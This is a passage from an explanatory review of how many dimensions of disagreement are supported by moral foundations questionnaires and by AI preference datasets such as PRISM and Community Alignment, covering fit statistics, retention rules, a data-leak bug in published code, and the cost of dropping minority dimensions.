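When Atari and colleagues analysed each country separately, they allowed 21 pairs of statements to correlate beyond what their shared foundation explained. These include all three pairs among the statements about one's country. If those three correlations are positive, they capture what a seventh dimension for patriotism would, although the published number remains six. Even with these adjustments, the average CFI was only 0.89.

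The evidence for separating equality from proportionality is stronger. People's scores on the two correlated at only 0.21 on average across the 19 populations, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. People who value equality also tend to place themselves further left politically, while people who value proportionality tend to place themselves further right. Combining the two into a single fairness score would partly cancel out these opposite associations.

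Atari and colleagues also compared how well the two questionnaires predict 30 other scores, such as religiosity and support for redistribution. The MFQ-2 explained 37 per cent of the variance on average and the first MFQ 30 per cent. But the MFQ-2 remained significantly better when they left out proportionality. Much of the improvement must therefore come from better items, so it is weak evidence that six foundations are better than five.

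### Seven foundations in the first questionnaire

Zakharin and Bates returned to the 30 items of the first MFQ and found seven foundations. They recruited 2,271 people in Britain, analysed the 2,039 who passed attention checks, and randomly divided them into two halves. They built the model on one half in five steps:

1. Start with the five foundations and add two dimensions for the question formats, one for relevance items and one for agreement items.
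2. Add the individualising and binding groups as dimensions that affect the items directly.
3. Look for items that still correlate and give them their own foundations.
4. Add a general dimension on which items can load positively or negatively.
5. Add a second general dimension on which all loadings must be positive.

The third step raised the number of foundations from five to seven. Purity split into purity, which covers disgusting or unnatural acts, and sanctity, which covers God's approval, chastity and the different roles of men and women. Loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and immediate group. Sanctity and loyalty to country have only three items each, and one item in each came from authority.

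The full model has 13 dimensions: seven foundations, two broad groups, two question formats and two general dimensions. Zakharin and Bates's "seven" counts only the dimensions they interpret as foundations. A retention rule based on eigenvalues would count any of the 13 that was strong enough, however it was interpreted.

Zakharin and Bates built their model on half of their British sample and tested every step on the other half and on four existing datasets. The total of 11,496 people includes those they later excluded. The table shows how much each change raised the CFI. For the British sample, the last two columns come from the test half.

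| Sample | Two groups replaced by five foundations | Question formats added | Broad groups added | Five foundations replaced by seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2,039 people | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| Moral psychology website, 7,130 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| United States, 1,052 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| United States, about 550 | 0.103 | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
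| China, 452 | 0.022 | 0.187 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Parameters added | 9 | 30 | 31 | 11 |

Replacing five foundations with seven improved the fit in every sample by a small and fairly constant amount. In three of the five samples, allowing for the question format improved the fit more than replacing two broad groups with five foundations did, and the difference was greatest in China. Part of what looks like moral structure in this questionnaire therefore comes from people differing in how they respond to the two kinds of question, although the format dimensions also had more parameters.

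The published figures show what would have been retained under BIC. In the half used to build the model, the two extra foundations lower the deviance by 147, more than the BIC penalty of 76 for their 11 parameters. BIC also favours including them in every other sample. The second general dimension lowers the deviance by 130, which exceeds the AIC penalty of 60 but not the BIC penalty of 208. BIC favours including this dimension only in the website sample, which is by far the largest.

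This second general dimension might be acquiescence or an overall concern with morality. As Zakharin and Bates point out, the questionnaire has no reverse-worded items that could separate the two.

Two things limit how firmly the study supports seven foundations. Zakharin and Bates compared seven foundations with five, but did not test six or eight. They also set a minimum of 0.95 for the TLI, an index that resembles the CFI but penalises extra parameters, and their final model reached it only in the website sample.

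The MFQ-2 data independently support part of the result. Statements about country and family also separated there, although the team wanted a single loyalty foundation. The team had written new statements, so a wording effect in three old items could not explain the separation. The division of purity has weaker support. In the MFQ-2, statements about chastity and virginity have loadings of about 0.8 on purity, while one about natural medicines has a loading of only 0.25, but they did not form separate dimensions.

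### Lists that count something else

Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) proposed another seven dimensions (family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property), based on a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They left out purity because they consider it non-moral, and a questionnaire without purity items cannot yield a purity dimension. They also fitted a seven-dimension model to the first MFQ, but its dimensions were the five foundations and the two question formats. It is therefore a coincidence that three different models in this literature have seven dimensions.

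Some other lists classify cases. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are short scenarios in which someone violates one of the foundations, so their categories describe kinds of wrongdoing. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online decision-making tools, models moral judgement with 15 dimensions that describe features of the cases. It chose these dimensions for their ability to predict judgements.

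The features that affect people's judgements can far outnumber the dimensions on which people disagree. Suppose a judgement is the sum of 15 features, each multiplied by the weight a person gives it. If everyone used the same weights, a model would need all 15 features to predict the judgements, but subtracting the item averages would leave no disagreement. If people differed only in the weight they gave to one feature, there would be one dimension of disagreement. There can be at most as many dimensions as features, and the actual number depends on how many weights vary independently between people.

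### When no number of dimensions explains much

Studies of concrete cases raise a different doubt about the published counts. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi had 1,000 annotators judge 20 dilemmas for *Scruples* (2020), a collection of ethical judgements about everyday situations. They fitted models with different numbers of latent traits, or dimensions, but none explained much of the deviance.

The data may still contain dimensions even when a factorisation explains little of the variance. In the idealised Gaussian model, the detection threshold for 20 items and 1,000 annotators is a signal strength of 1.14. A dimension of that strength accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total variance, so an analyst could detect several and still explain very little.

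Dimensions explain more of the variance in questionnaires than in sets of unrelated dilemmas, partly because questionnaire items repeat each other. In the analysis of 73 MFQ-2 statements, six dimensions account for about 49 per cent of the variance, but the statements include a dozen or so versions of each idea, and the figure includes differences between countries. Each dimension has fewer chances to show up in a set of unrelated dilemmas. Most disagreement about the dilemmas may come from the details of particular cases, or from answers that people would change if asked again.

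The political scientist Jack Blumenau found that interactions between ideology and foundation explain little of the variation in moral judgements. Such an interaction would exist if, for example, conservatives judged disloyalty especially harshly compared with other wrongs. His finding is compatible with the well-replicated differences between liberals and conservatives on the questionnaires. If two equally large groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations in how harshly they judge disloyalty, a large sample will show the difference clearly, but group membership explains only 4 per cent of the variance.

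Blumenau's result covers only disagreement that follows ideology, whereas the *Scruples* models could have found a dimension of any kind. Both results suggest that even a correct count of foundations can leave most disagreement about real cases unexplained.

### The same people, two questionnaires

In most comparisons between these studies, the items, the annotators and the rule all differ. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, kept the people and the method the same. They gave 1,496 students in Ghent the MFQ and the Sacredness Scale, each with 20 items covering the same five foundations. On the Sacredness Scale, respondents state how much money they would need to do something wrong, such as kicking a dog in the head. The table gives the CFI for each number of dimensions.

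| Dimensions | 20-item MFQ | Sacredness Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 5 | No solution | 0.94 |

De Buck and Pauwels kept three dimensions for the MFQ, despite the poor fit, and five for the Sacredness Scale. With five dimensions on the MFQ, fairness and purity correlated so highly that the calculation failed.

The sample was probably large enough to separate five dimensions. The reliability figures imply that MFQ items for the same foundation correlate at about 0.19. If the foundations correlated at 0.5, each dimension after the first would have a signal strength of about 1.5 in the idealised model, above this sample's detection threshold of 1.12. The failure therefore probably comes from the short questionnaire, whose items don't form the five groups the theory assigns them to.

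The support for five dimensions in the Sacredness Scale is not clear-cut. A single dimension gives a CFI of 0.90, and adding four more raises it by only 0.04. When De Buck and Pauwels combined the foundations into three scores, the correlations between them ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, so one broad dimension accounts for about 85 per cent of their variance. That dimension could reflect general moral strictness, or how readily people put a price on anything. A rule that looks for large gaps between eigenvalues might well return one dimension, while a comparison of fit returns five.

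### Are two, five and seven levels of one structure?

A common defence is that the counts describe the same structure at different levels of detail. On this view, two broad groups contain five foundations, which in turn contain narrower ones. Graham and colleagues anticipated this in 2011, when they compared the foundations to continents and suggested that one might turn out to be two, like Eurasia. The defence is reasonable in principle, and its predictions can be tested against published data.

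If the broad groups affect answers only through the foundations, they restrict how the foundations correlate. Five foundations have ten correlations, and a hierarchy with two broad groups must reproduce all ten from six numbers. Five of these are how strongly each foundation depends on its group, and the sixth is the correlation between the groups. One resulting restriction is that care's correlation with loyalty divided by its correlation with authority must equal the same ratio for fairness.

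In all five of Zakharin and Bates's samples, this hierarchy fitted slightly worse than five freely correlated foundations. Its AIC was 35 to 296 points worse, even though having four fewer parameters reduced its penalty by 8. The model fitted better when the broad groups affected the items directly. Such direct effects add two dimensions to the count, whereas groups that work only through the foundations add none. Models with direct effects often fit well because they are flexible, but this one also improved the fit in the held-out half and in the other four datasets.

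The defence also requires each narrower foundation to belong to a single broader one. Atari and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 1,410 people, mostly Americans. The table shows how each new score correlates with the old ones.

| New score (MFQ-2) | Old care | Old fairness | Old loyalty | Old authority | Old purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Equality | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
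| Proportionality | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Authority | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The two broad groups are easy to see. New loyalty correlates almost as strongly with old authority as with old loyalty, and hardly at all with old care or fairness. Proportionality does not fit this pattern. In theory it is half of the old fairness foundation, but it correlates more strongly with old authority than with old fairness. Moving from five foundations to six therefore split fairness in two and also added a concern that the old fairness items barely measured.

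The seven foundations don't divide the original five neatly either, since both of the new ones took an item from authority. They also don't subdivide the six, because Zakharin and Bates split loyalty and purity, while Atari and colleagues split only fairness. All seven fit within the two broad groups. A questionnaire with enough items for every proposed split might yield eight foundations.

The broad groups are less stable across populations. Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the six MFQ-2 scores with a network method, which links two scores if they still correlate after accounting for the other four. In an American sample of 515 people, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four scores formed another. Of the 19 other populations, only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two clusters, and in Peru equality was grouped with purity. The other 16 had a single cluster.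 Atari and colleagues conclude that the division into individualising and binding foundations depends on culture. Purity also correlated about as strongly with care and fairness (0.69) as with loyalty and authority (0.72) in the Ghent students' answers to the short MFQ, although the theory counts it as a binding foundation.

The single clusters could also result from small samples or a tendency to agree with statements, rather than from culture. Each of the 19 samples had only about 205 people, compared with 515 in the American sample, and the network method removes weak links using a penalty related to BIC, so the division might be harder to detect in the smaller samples. Repeating the analysis on random groups of 205 Americans would show whether the two clusters still appear at that size. The final MFQ-2 also has no reverse-worded statements, so a strong tendency to agree would raise the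 correlations between all six scores and could merge two clusters into one.

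## How many dimensions do AI preference datasets support?

Chatbot developers collect judgements on a larger scale than most moral psychologists do. An annotator reads two or more AI responses to a prompt and picks the best one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. A standard reward model gives a response the same score for everyone. Several teams have fitted models whose scores differ from person to person, so they had to decide how many dimensions to use to represent those differences. One team settled on six, while another found that no number of dimensions it tried predicted real choices better than zero dimensions did.

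### Base reward functions

These teams use versions of the logistic model described earlier. Each of K base reward functions gives every response a score, and each annotator has K weights:

annotator's reward for a response = weight 1 × base score 1 + … + weight K × base score K

For example, one base function might measure detail and another warmth. The logistic function turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability of choosing the first.

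People who talk to a chatbot rarely judge the same responses, so the model can't store a separate loading for every item. Instead, it uses base functions to calculate the base scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Two people who judged different responses can provide evidence about the same base function, as long as the embeddings of those responses have something in common.

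K is not always the number of dimensions of disagreement. In LoRe, one of the methods below, an annotator's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With two base functions and a first weight of w, the reward is

w × base 1 + (1 − w) × base 2 = base 2 + w × (base 1 − base 2)

The first term on the right is the same for everyone, so two base functions give one dimension of disagreement, and K give K − 1. The other methods allow any weights, so K base functions can produce up to K dimensions of disagreement, or fewer if some of them describe what everybody likes.

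### Two datasets of real choices

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then talked to 21 language models. Each participant had about six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at every turn.

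The dataset contains 68,371 rated responses, but participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not rate the same items. Each column of a disagreement matrix would contain only one rating, and subtracting the item averages would leave only zeros. Only a model that uses embeddings or similar features can compare these participants.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so part of the dataset has the overlap between annotators that PRISM lacks.

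| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 (of birth) | 5 |
| Judgements | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons |
| Shared items | None by design | 2,582 sets with at least ten annotators |
| Typical data per person in Eldagla and colleagues' tests | 15 held-out pairs | 225 pairs in total |

Zhang and colleagues built the dataset because the responses people choose between limit which disagreements a dataset can contain. Some people struggling with a loss would like a chatbot's answer to draw on their faith, while others would like a secular answer. If every response is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference.

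The Community Alignment team measured the gap on two dimensions that political scientists had found in the World Values Survey. One sets traditional and religious values against secular ones, and the other sets economic and physical security ("survival") against self-expression. When a language model answered an everyday prompt four times independently, at least one answer was traditional in only 15 per cent of cases, and at least one favoured survival values in 30 per cent. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values in one go raised these shares to 60 and 53 per cent, and the team used this approach to collect its dataset. PRISM used independently generated responses, so it may contain few choices that could reveal either dimension.

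People say they want different things from AI systems. In the survey that preceded the PRISM conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about the importance of matching the user's values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

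Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found wide variation on both value dimensions. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each: one at either end of a value dimension, a balanced one and a default one. The researchers scored the two ends as 0 and 1 and the balanced response as 0.5, then averaged each person's scores. Some of the variation is probably noise. If the prompts divide evenly, a participant saw about seven for each dimension, and averages of seven random choices have a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing the scores from two halves of each person's answers would show how much of the variation is consistent. The survey can't show that there are two dimensions, because the researchers chose both before they wrote the responses.

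### Six base functions for simulated people

Shenfeld and colleagues compared values of K for their method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), on PRISM prompts. They gave the model 40 answers from each new user and tested how well it predicted that user's other choices. Predictions improved as K rose to six base functions, but gained little after that. A scree plot of the training table bends at about the same place, so they suggest choosing K from the plot, which is less work than testing every value.

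Two retention rules therefore agree on six, but the choices came from a language model. PRISM has no shared items, so the team created some in four steps:

1. They selected 2,262 controversial prompts from PRISM and took one existing response to each.
2. For each prompt, they picked a PRISM participant at random and had a language model rewrite the response to suit that person. The original and the rewritten version formed a pair.
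3. They drew 50 participants for each pair and gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a profile of each one. The profile included demographic details, the participant's description of their values, and their ratings of eight qualities of AI responses.
4. GPT-4o chose the response that the person in the profile would prefer. It saw each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the first response.

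The result was about 110,000 simulated choices. Six base functions describe how GPT-4o's choices vary with these profiles, but the participants themselves may have chosen differently. If GPT-4o relied mainly on a person's age, religion and preferred style, the table would have few dimensions however varied the real people were. GPT-4o could also exaggerate the differences between groups and make a dimension look stronger than it is. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which such simulated judgements correlated highly with human ones. That correlation supports using the simulation to predict choices, but simulated people could still vary along fewer dimensions than real ones. The agreement between the two rules is not evidence against this, because both used the same simulated choices.

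Gaps in the table may also have hidden weaker dimensions. The simulated choices fill about 3 per cent of the table of 1,500 participants by 2,262 pairs, and the team trained on 80 per cent of the participants and 80 per cent of the pairs. In an idealised calculation with random gaps, a dimension stands out from the noise only if its share of the variance in the complete table is more than

1 ÷ (share of cells filled × √(annotators × items))

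With 1,200 participants, 1,810 pairs and one cell in thirty filled, a dimension must explain about 2 per cent of the variance to be detectable. Any number of weaker dimensions could lie beyond the bend in the scree plot.

The number of base functions that can be supported also depends on the budget of 40 answers, because each extra function adds a weight to estimate from them. A larger budget could support more functions. Shenfeld and colleagues describe six functions as a trade-off between detail and the amount of data required from each user.

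The team could have checked the scree plot against a known structure using another dataset, which has 84 simulated users. Each user has two traits from seven opposing pairs, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal, which suggests about seven dimensions. The team used eight base functions for this dataset and had GPT-4 label the strongest components. Some labels matched the original traits, such as "Informal vs. Formal", but the team did not report whether the scree plot bends at seven.

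PReF did work with real people in one experiment, which used the base functions from the 84 simulated users. The 28 volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices that were used to estimate their weights, then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. Volunteers chose the personalised answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57 to 77 per cent). The experiment did not include answers tailored to the average volunteer, so some or all of the advantage could come from tastes that the volunteers shared. If all of it did, explaining the result would not require any dimension of disagreement.

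### LoRe and a clue in the formatting

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted their model to the choices that PRISM's participants actually made. They split 1,286 participants into two equal groups, learned the base functions from one group, and estimated only the weights for the other. They also tested the model on summaries of Reddit posts, using choices by 40 annotators. The table shows accuracy on held-out choices, averaged over both groups.

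| Model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| One reward function fitted to everyone | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 66.5% |

Even if these figures are right, they don't give a number of dimensions. Bose and colleagues used validation to choose the number of base functions from candidates ranging from 2 to 50, but did not report the number they selected.

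The PRISM figure is also in doubt. Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code and found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the embedding model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation in both the visible and hidden pairs, and held-out accuracy was about 98 per cent. When the team formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the existing reward model.

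The leak also made the data appear to have only one dimension. All the base functions converged on the single direction in the embeddings that detected the punctuation, and the nearly perfect predictions would have seemed to support a count of one.

Eldagla and colleagues write that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the gap between the two teams' results to the preprocessing error. That leaves unclear why the later team's run reached 98 per cent when the LoRe paper reports 71 per cent. The published baseline with a single reward function used the same embeddings and could have benefited from the punctuation just as much, but it reached only 62.5 per cent. The published experiments may therefore have contained a weaker form of the error. A corrected run by the original team would show how much of the improvement on PRISM remains.

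The Reddit result may be more reliable, since those annotators made about 4,000 choices each and LoRe's reported advantage over a single reward function is a modest 2.8 percentage points. But LoRe and the single function differ in more than personalisation. A cleaner test of personalisation would remove only the individual differences from the fitted model.

### Removing the individual differences

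Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition for that test. It splits each annotator's weights into two parts:

annotator's weights = shared weights + annotator's deviation

Setting all the deviations to zero leaves one reward function for everyone, with no dimensions of disagreement. If the full model predicts hidden choices better than this reduced model, the dimensions have predictive value.

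The team used 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment and fitted the model five times each with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 base functions. On average across these fits, removing the deviations lowered held-out accuracy by 0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six choices out of 9,010 held-out pairs. The model's advantage over the existing reward model therefore came almost entirely from the shared weights.

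A penalty on the deviations could have caused this result by shrinking them too much, so the team tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. The deviations gave no gain at any strength. They also gave no gain among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

Another test used 140 annotators to learn the base functions and shared weights. For each of the other 60, it estimated only the deviation, using between 5 and 50 choices.

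| Choices from the new annotator | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy with the deviation added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personalisation made the predictions slightly worse at every budget, because the deviations fitted chance patterns in the few available choices. It gave no reliable gain on PRISM either. Across 1,029 participants and 15,754 hidden pairs, a participant's own reward function predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen other participant's did.

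It is risky to name a shared preference from its learned direction alone, because different combinations of 4,096 numbers can produce nearly the same ranking. When the team split 941 Community Alignment annotators in half and fitted each half separately, the two shared directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical directions. But their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. The shared preferences also differed between datasets. The direction learned from PRISM predicted 60 per cent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 64 per cent for the existing reward model.

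### Could this method have found a dimension?

A null result is informative only if the method would have detected a real dimension. Eldagla and colleagues checked this by planting preferences in the PRISM embeddings. They assigned participants to two groups, removed any existing preference along one direction, and made one group favour that direction and the other oppose it. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the planted preference to 83 per cent with it, although the model had only 15 pairs per person. A single reward function for everyone stayed at 57 per cent.

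The method can therefore find a strong divide with as little data as PRISM provides. However, even the weakest planted preference was about 32 times as large as the natural variation along a random direction. It was half as long as a typical difference between two embeddings, and because an embedding has 4,096 numbers, a typical difference extends along a random direction by only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length. Planting much weaker preferences would show how small a disagreement the method can detect.

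The other control was an artificial population of 60 personas who judged the same 1,200 responses. Each persona liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, so the right number of dimensions was certainly above zero. In one run, a persona's own reward function predicted 91 per cent of its held-out choices, compared with 52 per cent for a shared function.

The same control shows that held-out accuracy can be a poor guide to the number of dimensions. The team built the personas from ten concepts, but a single base function predicted 89 per cent of choices, and accuracy levelled off by four functions. Part of the gap arises because the concepts overlap. The 12 concepts from which the team selected these ten amount to about five dimensions, by a measure that gives little weight to weak dimensions.

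For the real data, Eldagla and colleagues report how the deviations affect accuracy, but not how they affect held-out likelihood. Accuracy ignores differences in how strongly people prefer the same response, so the deviations could have captured such differences without changing the reported accuracy.

The team tested only one embedding model, which had been trained to produce a single reward for everyone. That training could weaken features on which people disagree, since they would be of little use for predicting an average preference. The team also modelled rewards as a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. This form might miss some lasting preferences, such as wanting long answers about medicine but short ones about films. The ± 0.0019 is the spread between fits to the same 200 people, so it does not measure how much the result might change with a different sample of annotators.

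The two teams' findings on Community Alignment are compatible. People may choose differently when responses express opposing values, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey, but differ too little or too irregularly on ordinary prompts for this model to predict. Researchers can check this without embeddings by using the items that more than one person annotated. If two annotators who agree on some shared items also tend to agree on others, the data contain at least one lasting dimension.

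### Numbers that count something else

Other studies of the same kind of data report 21 or 100 "preferences", but these numbers don't count dimensions along which annotators differ.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one in 550,000 pairs, then ran a principal component analysis on the differences. This produces one component per embedding dimension, 2,048 or 4,096 for two of their models. They kept the 100 components with the largest eigenvalues and found that using more did not improve predictions further.

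Luo and colleagues pooled all pairs regardless of who had judged them, and GPT had supplied some of the labels, so the components can't describe how people differ. The components describe how AI responses to the same prompt differ, and they hardly depend on which response was chosen. Reversing a choice turns a difference z into −z, but the components are computed from the covariance matrix, which is the average of zzᵀ, and (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ. The components would therefore be the same if every annotator had chosen at random, apart from any effect on the average difference, which Luo and colleagues subtract first.

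The method uses preferences when it weights the components to match a small set of examples, such as five choices that favour humorous answers. The useful number of components depends on this step, and with only three examples, fewer than 100 could work better. In one test, the 100 components reached 90 per cent accuracy after weighting, compared with 85 per cent for 100 random directions and 71 per cent for a single trained reward function. Most of the improvement over the single function therefore came from having many directions, even random ones.

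*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that 21 named categories, selected from nearly 5,000 distinct preferences, capture more than 89 per cent of the variation in preferences across individuals. This resembles keeping enough dimensions to explain a fixed share of the variance, so a different target would give a different number. Named categories can also overlap. If mostly the same people like concise answers and plain language, those two categories correspond to one dimension of disagreement.

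*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each input with a few features from a long list. The analyst usually sets the length of the list before training. To interpret their reward directions, Eldagla and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features and allowed 256 to be active for any one response. These numbers determine how finely the network divides up the content of the responses. Some features may matter to every annotator in the same way, and those add no dimension of disagreement.

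*What's In My Human Feedback?* also reports that giving annotators individual weights on subjective features improved predictions on Community Alignment, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from individual weights there. A ready-made list of features may help because the model doesn't have to infer from people's choices the dimensions on which they disagree. Comparing both methods' likelihoods on the same held-out choices from the same annotators would show whether the features account for the difference.

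## How many dimensions should be kept for a given purpose, and how should the choice be reported?

The best number of dimensions depends on what the analyst will use them for, and on how much harm would come from keeping too many or too few. Shenfeld and colleagues chose six base functions partly to suit a limit of 40 answers per user. A psychologist who claims that people differ along six values would worry instead that one of the six is noise.

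### The costs of keeping too few or too many

If the analyst drops a real dimension, people who differ only along it look alike, and distinct disagreements can merge into one. Suppose a questionnaire measures loyalty to family and loyalty to country, and the analyst keeps a single loyalty dimension. Someone who cares a great deal about family and very little about country gets an average score, and so does someone with the opposite views.

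Fava, in *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, simulated questionnaires with 75 to 450 respondents and extracted too few or too many dimensions. Leaving out a single dimension lost much of the information, and no sample size or strength of loading reliably prevented this. Adding superfluous dimensions lost little when the items had loadings of 0.6 or 0.8. Keeping too many therefore looks safer than keeping too few when items load this strongly, but moral questionnaires often have weaker items. In the Ghent students' answers to the short MFQ, items for the same foundation correlated at about 0.19, which implies loadings of about 0.44. That is close to 0.4, the weakest loading Fava tested, and the finding that superfluous dimensions lose little does not extend to that condition.

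Unnecessary dimensions do most harm when researchers interpret them. According to *Risky Business*, researchers then build theories on distinctions that don't exist. They may also find different false dimensions in different populations and try to explain the difference. Scores also become less reliable. If ten items measure one attitude and correlate at 0.19, their average has a reliability of 0.70. If researchers split them into two supposed attitudes of five items each, each score has a reliability of 0.54.

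Each extra dimension also requires more answers from every new person. In the idealised running example, an analyst who knows the loadings exactly and uses items of typical strength needs 30 ÷ (signal strength − 1) answers per person for estimated positions to have a squared correlation of 0.5 with the true ones. That is 6 answers for the first dimension, 20 for the second and 100 for the third. By this standard, a chatbot that asks 20 questions can use at most two dimensions.

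### Matching the rule to the purpose

Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, separate the goal of describing the population as accurately as possible from the goal of predicting new samples drawn from it. They simulated populations with main and minor dimensions and found that different rules suited each goal.

For describing the population, they recommend keeping the smallest number of dimensions for which the lower end of the 90 per cent confidence interval for RMSEA, an index of misfit per degree of freedom, is below 0.05. This rule recovered the number of main dimensions well in samples of 100 to 3,000 people. For prediction, AIC did best. The best number of dimensions for prediction rises with the sample size, because more data make the estimates of minor dimensions accurate enough to be useful.

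Preacher and colleagues also analysed 30 questions about personal values, written to measure three dimensions: academic achievement, social love and independence. They fitted models to the answers of 212 Colorado school students and tested them on another 213.

| Dimensions | Rule that selects this number | Change in held-out deviance from adding the last dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | BIC | −324 |
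| 4 | RMSEA, lower bound | −22 |
| 5 | RMSEA | +2 |
| 6 | | −13 |
| 7 | Held-out likelihood | −9 |
| 8 | AIC | +23 |

(The paper's text gives three for the lower bound, but its value at three dimensions is 0.051, just above the limit.)

The five rules give five different numbers, but a researcher who needs good predictions would lose little by keeping three dimensions. The third dimension lowers the held-out deviance by 324, and the next four together lower it by only 42. A claim that students differ along seven values would rely on these small later gains, which may be due to chance.

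For prediction, held-out likelihood is the natural criterion for choosing the number of dimensions, provided the test gives the model only as many answers per person as it will have in use. A system that shows each user one response needs only the dimensions that change which response ranks first. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls these "decision-relevant directions" and examines when differences between users allow preference data to identify them.

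A dimension can improve predictions by capturing wording effects or a tendency to agree, so a good prediction score is not enough to support a claim about human values. The analyst should also set a minimum signal strength in advance and check whether the same dimension appears with new items and in new populations.

Summaries meant to represent a whole population must meet a different standard, because a dimension can matter a great deal to a few people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes fitting base reward functions with separate weights for each annotator, then selecting a jury from the resulting models. If the base functions leave out what distinguishes a minority, jurors from that minority will vote much like everyone else.

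*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) illustrates how a component of a summary can matter much more for some groups than for others. It approximates the preferences of demographic groups by combining several AI models. For most ways of dividing the population, the error levelled off with two or three models, but dividing it by religion required four or five. The approximations for the Mormon and Jewish groups relied heavily on particular models, so removing one of those could raise the error for these groups far more than the average error.

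### The dimension of a small minority

Suppose the average answers of two groups lie a distance d apart along one axis, and the smaller group makes up a share q of the population. The gap between the groups adds this much variance:

q(1 − q)d²

If two groups of annotators differ by d on a dimension, an even split between them adds 0.25d² to the variance, and a 5 per cent minority adds 0.0475d², about a fifth as much. The number of annotators needed is inversely proportional to the square of this variance, so the minority's dimension needs about 28 times as many annotators with the same items.

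The next table applies this to 30 items in the idealised model, with a noise variance of 1 and d² = 6. At that distance, the groups' average answers could differ by 0.45 noise standard deviations on every item, and two groups of equal size produce a dimension as strong as the second one in the running example.

| Smaller group's share | Signal strength | Annotators needed | Members of the smaller group among them |
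|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 14 | 7 |
| 20% | 1.96 | 33 | 7 |
| 10% | 1.54 | 103 | 10 |
| 5% | 1.29 | 370 | 18 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 8,500 | 85 |

With 200 annotators, the dimension of the 5 per cent minority is too weak to detect, so the usual rules would drop it. If the two groups are a distance d apart on this dimension, then after the analyst subtracts the item averages, majority members are 0.05d from zero and minority members are 0.95d from it. Dropping the dimension therefore gives each minority member a squared error 361 times as large as each majority member's. The minority accounts for 95 per cent of the added error, while the average error for the whole population hardly changes. This happens even when the analyst treats every annotator equally and applies the rule correctly.

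### Remedies and their drawbacks

Researchers can oversample the minority by recruiting more of its members than its share of the population. If the minority makes up half of the sample, its dimension is as easy to find as one that splits the population evenly. But the researchers must know beforehand which group to recruit, so this doesn't help with disagreements nobody has thought of. The eigenvalues also describe the recruited sample, so the analyst should recalculate each dimension's variance with population weights before saying how large the disagreement is in the population.

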